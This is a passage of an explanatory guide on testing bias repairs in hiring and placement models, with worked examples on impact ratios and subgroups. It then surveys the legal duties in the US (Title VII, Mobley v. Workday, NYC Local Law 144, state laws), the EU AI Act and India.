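A repair has to work for people whose data wasn't used to design it. Suppose a developer compares 20 models that all have a true impact ratio of 0.75, and chance typically moves each measured ratio up or down by about 0.05. If these errors are independent, the highest measured ratio will typically be about 0.84, so that model will appear to pass the four-fifths rule. The developer should therefore finalize the model and its thresholds before testing them once on new data. The results should include each group's selection and error rates as well as the gaps between groups, because a gap can close when every group does worse.

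The employer then has to check each position separately, because a model that passes on a general sample can fail on the applicants for a particular job, as Bommasani and colleagues found with Pymetrics.

Subgroups need their own check, because a repair for one attribute can harm people who share another. In the earlier example with 100 applicants from each of four groups, the tool selected 60 men and 55 women from advantaged castes, and 55 men and 40 women from disadvantaged castes. Suppose a repair closes the gender gap by selecting 20 more women, all from advantaged castes:

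| Impact ratio | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Disadvantaged castes, compared with advantaged castes | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Women from disadvantaged castes, compared with the most selected group | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The repair meets its goal, but the results for disadvantaged castes as a whole now fail the four-fifths rule, and the women who were worst off fall further behind.

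A repair can also go out of date as cohorts change. The random draw of men from the middle band closed a gap that existed because fewer men had high marks at school. If men's marks matched women's the following year and the college kept the same rule, it would select about 58% of men and 49% of women. Weights and thresholds therefore need recalculating when the applicants, the employers or the model change.

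Small colleges will need several years of data to check a repair reliably. A college with 76 women a year would take nearly six years to reach the about 440 needed to reliably detect a nine-point gap in placement. The college should decide in advance how large a gap would make it withdraw the repair.

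## Meeting the legal duties

In the study by Assafuah and colleagues, separate thresholds for women and men closed more of the gap than any other repair, but an American employer that used them on applicants would probably break federal law. Legal duties for building, buying or auditing a model differ between countries and between American states, and many of the rules are new.

### Two kinds of discrimination in US federal law

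Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects disabled people.

Disparate treatment requires intent, and proof that an employer knew its policy hurt a group is not enough. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) lists what an applicant has to show: that they belong to a protected group, that they were qualified, that they didn't get the job, and that either similar people outside the group did better or something else points to discrimination.

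An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate. Congress wrote the three-step test for disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The applicant must first link a specific practice to a significant disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

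If an American employer interviewed only those of the 215 students who scored 70% or more in the school exam, the men's selection rate would be 74% of the women's, and the cut-off would be the obvious cause. But the gap has a p-value of 0.07, so a court might not find it significant. If it did, the employer would have to show that school marks matter for the work. The file can't be used to show this because it records who got a job, not who did one well. A rejected man could then propose a cut-off of 60%, which would raise the men's selection rate to 96% of the women's. The employer would reply that this means 165 interviews instead of 87.

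In age cases the employer has an easier defence, because it only needs a reasonable factor other than age.

These laws also cover employment agencies, which include anyone who regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, whether or not they are paid for it. An American college's placement office seems to fit that definition, so it could be liable if it refused to refer students because of race or sex.

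### Adjusting scores by group

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Age and disability aren't on that list. Congress passed the ban in response to public employment services that had ranked applicants only against others of their own race.

Game-based tests almost certainly count as employment-related tests. Whether résumé scores do is less clear. If they do, separate thresholds are illegal, and so is the random draw that admitted 18 men from the middle band of school marks while excluding women in that band.

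The legality of repairs made during training is less certain. Reweighting and fairness penalties use people's gender to build the model, but the finished model can apply one formula and one cut-off to everyone. The method of Pham and colleagues is riskier because it subtracts from each input the part that gender predicts, so a woman's mark counts for less than the same mark from a man. The safest repair is to choose the fairest of several equally accurate models, none of which uses a protected attribute to score anyone.

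A developer should compare models before scoring any real applicants, because discarding scores afterward can itself be discriminatory. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven had discriminated by race when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial makeup of the high scorers. An employer may discard results for that reason only if it has strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact.

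### Agency enforcement and private suits

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025, directing federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. Another federal memo against such enforcement was reported in June 2026. Neither can repeal a statute, and applicants can still sue. Under Title VII, an applicant must first file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), but can go to court even if the agency does nothing.

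The change still matters to applicants because the EEOC can investigate an employer, which few applicants can do themselves. The EEOC had also backed the plaintiff in the most important current case, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) mentions. Employers now face less risk of a federal investigation but about the same risk of a private suit, and a later administration could reverse the policy.

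### When a vendor is liable: Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that companies use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 without getting any of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

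Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't show that the discrimination laws covered Workday. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let an amended version proceed on one theory, that Workday acted as an agent of employers. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and a vendor can be an agent if employers have handed it a job they traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants.

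Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin also considered a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer wouldn't know, so it seems nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination unless the vendor could be liable as an agent. A vendor whose software learns its own criteria is therefore more exposed to liability than one whose software applies a rule the employer chose. Employers still can't escape liability by delegating their hiring.

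The judge rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

The disparate impact claims survived because they only had to be plausible at that stage. The hundred rejections are weak statistical evidence. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports testimony that companies received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Someone with that chance of an offer each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting none from 100 applications. For someone with a 3% chance each time, the probability would be about 1 in 20. Among so many applicants, some will be rejected 100 times without any discrimination, so the plaintiffs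 will need to compare outcomes between groups.

### The age claims

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, a group suit that people must opt into. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". This means Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation, and either the employer saw the result or Workday rejected the person automatically.

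Those words are hard to apply. Workday's Candidate Skills Match rates how well an application fits a job as strong, good, fair or low, and the order left the two sides to work out which ratings count as a recommendation. The plaintiffs also had to meet only a low standard at this stage, and the ruling's only direct effect was to let them notify other applicants. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and Lin answered that the number of people allegedly harmed was no reason to keep them uninformed.

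Workday also argued that its tools might affect older applicants differently at different employers. Lin held that plaintiffs can prove a common policy's net effect with statistics that pool all applicants, even if some employers show no gap. Pooling could help either side, because a nationwide average could hide the jobs in which older applicants did worst, as pooling hid adverse impact at Pymetrics.

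Whether rejected applicants can bring such claims depends on where they sue. On 6 March 2026 Lin held that the age law lets applicants, not only employees, sue over disparate impact. The federal appeals courts for the 7th and 11th Circuits have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the ruling unremarkable because applicants have brought these claims for years. That is fair for California, but an employer in Chicago or Atlanta is under a different rule. Lin has refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so the appeals court for California won't settle it soon.

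### Proxies for illness and secret bias tests

Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case in two ways. California's discrimination law can protect applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. A plaintiff who has asthma and survived cancer can also try to prove that the tools pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or a work history that fits treatment and recovery. Lin had dismissed this plaintiff's claim in March because it didn't explain how the software could detect illness.

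Workday told HR Dive that its technology uses only qualifications, not protected traits. That is a reasonable answer to a claim of disparate treatment but not to one of disparate impact, because career gaps and graduation years can also indicate protected traits.

The most important ruling for auditors came on 29 May 2026, when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to give the plaintiffs the data from Workday's own bias tests. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice and not business, and that it had never submitted the data to a regulator. Workday's public fact sheet mentions the testing, but that did not waive the privilege, so a vendor can advertise that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from plaintiffs.

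Some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the applicant data. But the plaintiffs couldn't get the employers' data from Workday either, because Beeler found that Workday doesn't control it.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run their bias testing under a lawyer's direction so that it stays privileged. This protects the company, but nobody outside can rely on the audit. A college or employer should decide before the work starts whether it wants privilege or an audit that others can rely on. When buying a tool, it can follow Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* and ask the vendor for documents on how it tests for bias and for contract terms on discrimination and data. It may be too late to get either after a dispute begins.

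### The hearing in March 2027

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed certification and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that its members would have to sue individually if that motion succeeds. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

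Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. The three disputed features come from two companies, were trained on different data, and work only if an employer turns them on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data they obtained doesn't include it.

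The missing age data is the most serious problem for the plaintiffs, because a disparate impact case needs a measured disparity. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation years instead to identify people to notify, and a statistical analysis might be able to use them too.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds because most applications end that way anyway. If a tool cut older applicants' chances of success from 8% to 5%, their accounts would hardly change. A proper test would compare older and younger applicants' success rates at both sets of employers.

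No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Scores as consumer reports: Kistler v. Eightfold

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold* argue that Eightfold's profiles of job applicants are consumer reports, like credit checks, so they don't need to show any gap between groups. According to HR Dive, they say that Eightfold, the vendor whose matching model passed a New York bias audit, collected information about applicants from unverified outside sources without their knowledge and ranked them by "likelihood of success". Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, an employer needs a person's permission to obtain a consumer report and must provide a copy before rejecting them because of it, and the person can dispute mistakes. If the theory succeeds, applicants could see and correct the information the tool used, which a bias audit doesn't let them do. The theory fits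 tools that gather outside data much better than tools that score only what the applicant submitted.

### New York City's audit law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since 5 July 2023. An employer or employment agency may use an automated tool to screen people for a job in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The duty falls on the employer, although a vendor can pay for the audit.

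The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by age or disability. If the tool gives a yes or no, the auditor uses selection rates. If it gives a score, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

The median rule can give a misleading result for a model with few distinct scores. The lookup table gives the 215 business students one of three scores, and the median is the middle one, 72%. Only students with 70% or more in the school exam score above the median, so the published ratio would be 0.74. If the employer interviewed everyone with a score above 50%, the ratio for interviews would be 0.96. An employer should also publish the ratio at its real cut-off.

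The audit has no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure could help a plaintiff. The audit may combine data from several employers, which can hide a disparity in individual jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data or hasn't used the tool before.

The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. If an employer has published nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, but they are rare. In an audit published in December 2025, the state comptroller found that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City staff had checked 32 companies and found one case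 of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

### Four state laws

| State | Main duty for employers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| California | Existing discrimination law applies to automated decisions, and employers keep the records for four years | 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, no zip codes as proxies, and notice that AI is in use | 1 January 2026 |
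| Colorado | "Reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems | End of June 2026, as planned in March 2026 |
| Connecticut | No defence that AI made the decision | 1 October 2026, according to Mills |

The Illinois law, House Bill 3773 of 2024, amends the state's Human Rights Act and is the only one of the four laws that names a particular proxy. Because it covers discriminatory effects, an employer can break it without knowing how its vendor's model works.

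California's rules are regulations under its existing discrimination law. They treat evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant when someone sues. An employer that wants credit for its tests will probably have to disclose them, so it can't easily use them as a defence and also keep the kind of secrecy Workday won in May.

As written, Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 places the most demanding duties on employers, including conducting impact assessments and giving rejected applicants a chance to appeal. It is also the least settled law, and legislators had already delayed its start from February to June 2026. Employers should check the current text before relying on either the date or the duties.

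Mills calls the employer liability provision in Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 the strictest in any state, which seems overstated. Lin had already written in 2024 that employers can't avoid liability by outsourcing their hiring, and Illinois bans the discriminatory effect itself.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, so a model that picks students for interviews would almost certainly be high-risk. In education, the category covers systems that decide admission or evaluate learning outcomes, including when those outcomes are used to steer a student's learning. A model used only to offer students coaching is a harder case, because a forecast of whether a student will get a job is not obviously an evaluation of learning outcomes.

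The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The employer must tell applicants that the system is in use and assign trained people to oversee it. The Act permits developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they can't detect or correct bias without it.

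These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for recruitment and education. The later date applies only if an amending regulation has been published in the EU's Official Journal, where employers can check. A separate ban on software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools has applied since 2 February 2025. It affects video interview tools that score how candidates come across.

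Whatever happens to the Act, older EU directives ban indirect discrimination (close to disparate impact) based on sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. They leave little room for group-based adjustment. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court of Justice allowed a public employer to prefer women for promotion where they were underrepresented, but only over equally qualified men and only if it considered each man's circumstances. Lowering the threshold for every woman would not meet that standard.

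### India

India has no equivalent of Title VII for private employers. The constitution's bans on discrimination by caste and sex mostly bind the state, including public colleges such as the IITs, so a student could probably challenge an IIT's own placement model under them. Most companies that recruit there are private, so unlike public employers, they don't have to reserve jobs for disadvantaged castes.

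The Code on Wages, in force since 21 November 2025, directly bars employers from discriminating by gender when they recruit for the same or similar work, except where the law restricts women's employment. A similar rule for women dates from 1976. The Code has no three-step test for disparate impact, so it is unclear whether a neutral screening tool that selects fewer women would break it.

Protection against caste discrimination is weaker. Criminal laws punish people who shut Dalits out of jobs because of untouchability, but a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person committed a particular act. A statistical gap does not prove this, even one as large as the 29 points Shukla found at interviews. A rejected student would have no clear claim against a private company on that evidence alone.

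The main duties of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 are due to start in May 2027, under rules that the government published in November 2025. A college or employer will then need a person's consent to use their data for a stated purpose, unless an exception applies. Consent to send a résumé to recruiters would not obviously cover using it to train a placement model. The Act has no special category for sensitive data, so it gives data about caste the same protection as a phone number.

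In 2023, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, published a standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. It describes how to assess the risk of bias, choose measures and thresholds, and test the system. The standard is voluntary, but a placement office could require it in a contract with a vendor. The office could also add a condition to its existing rules for visiting companies, asking them to report how many women and men passed each round.
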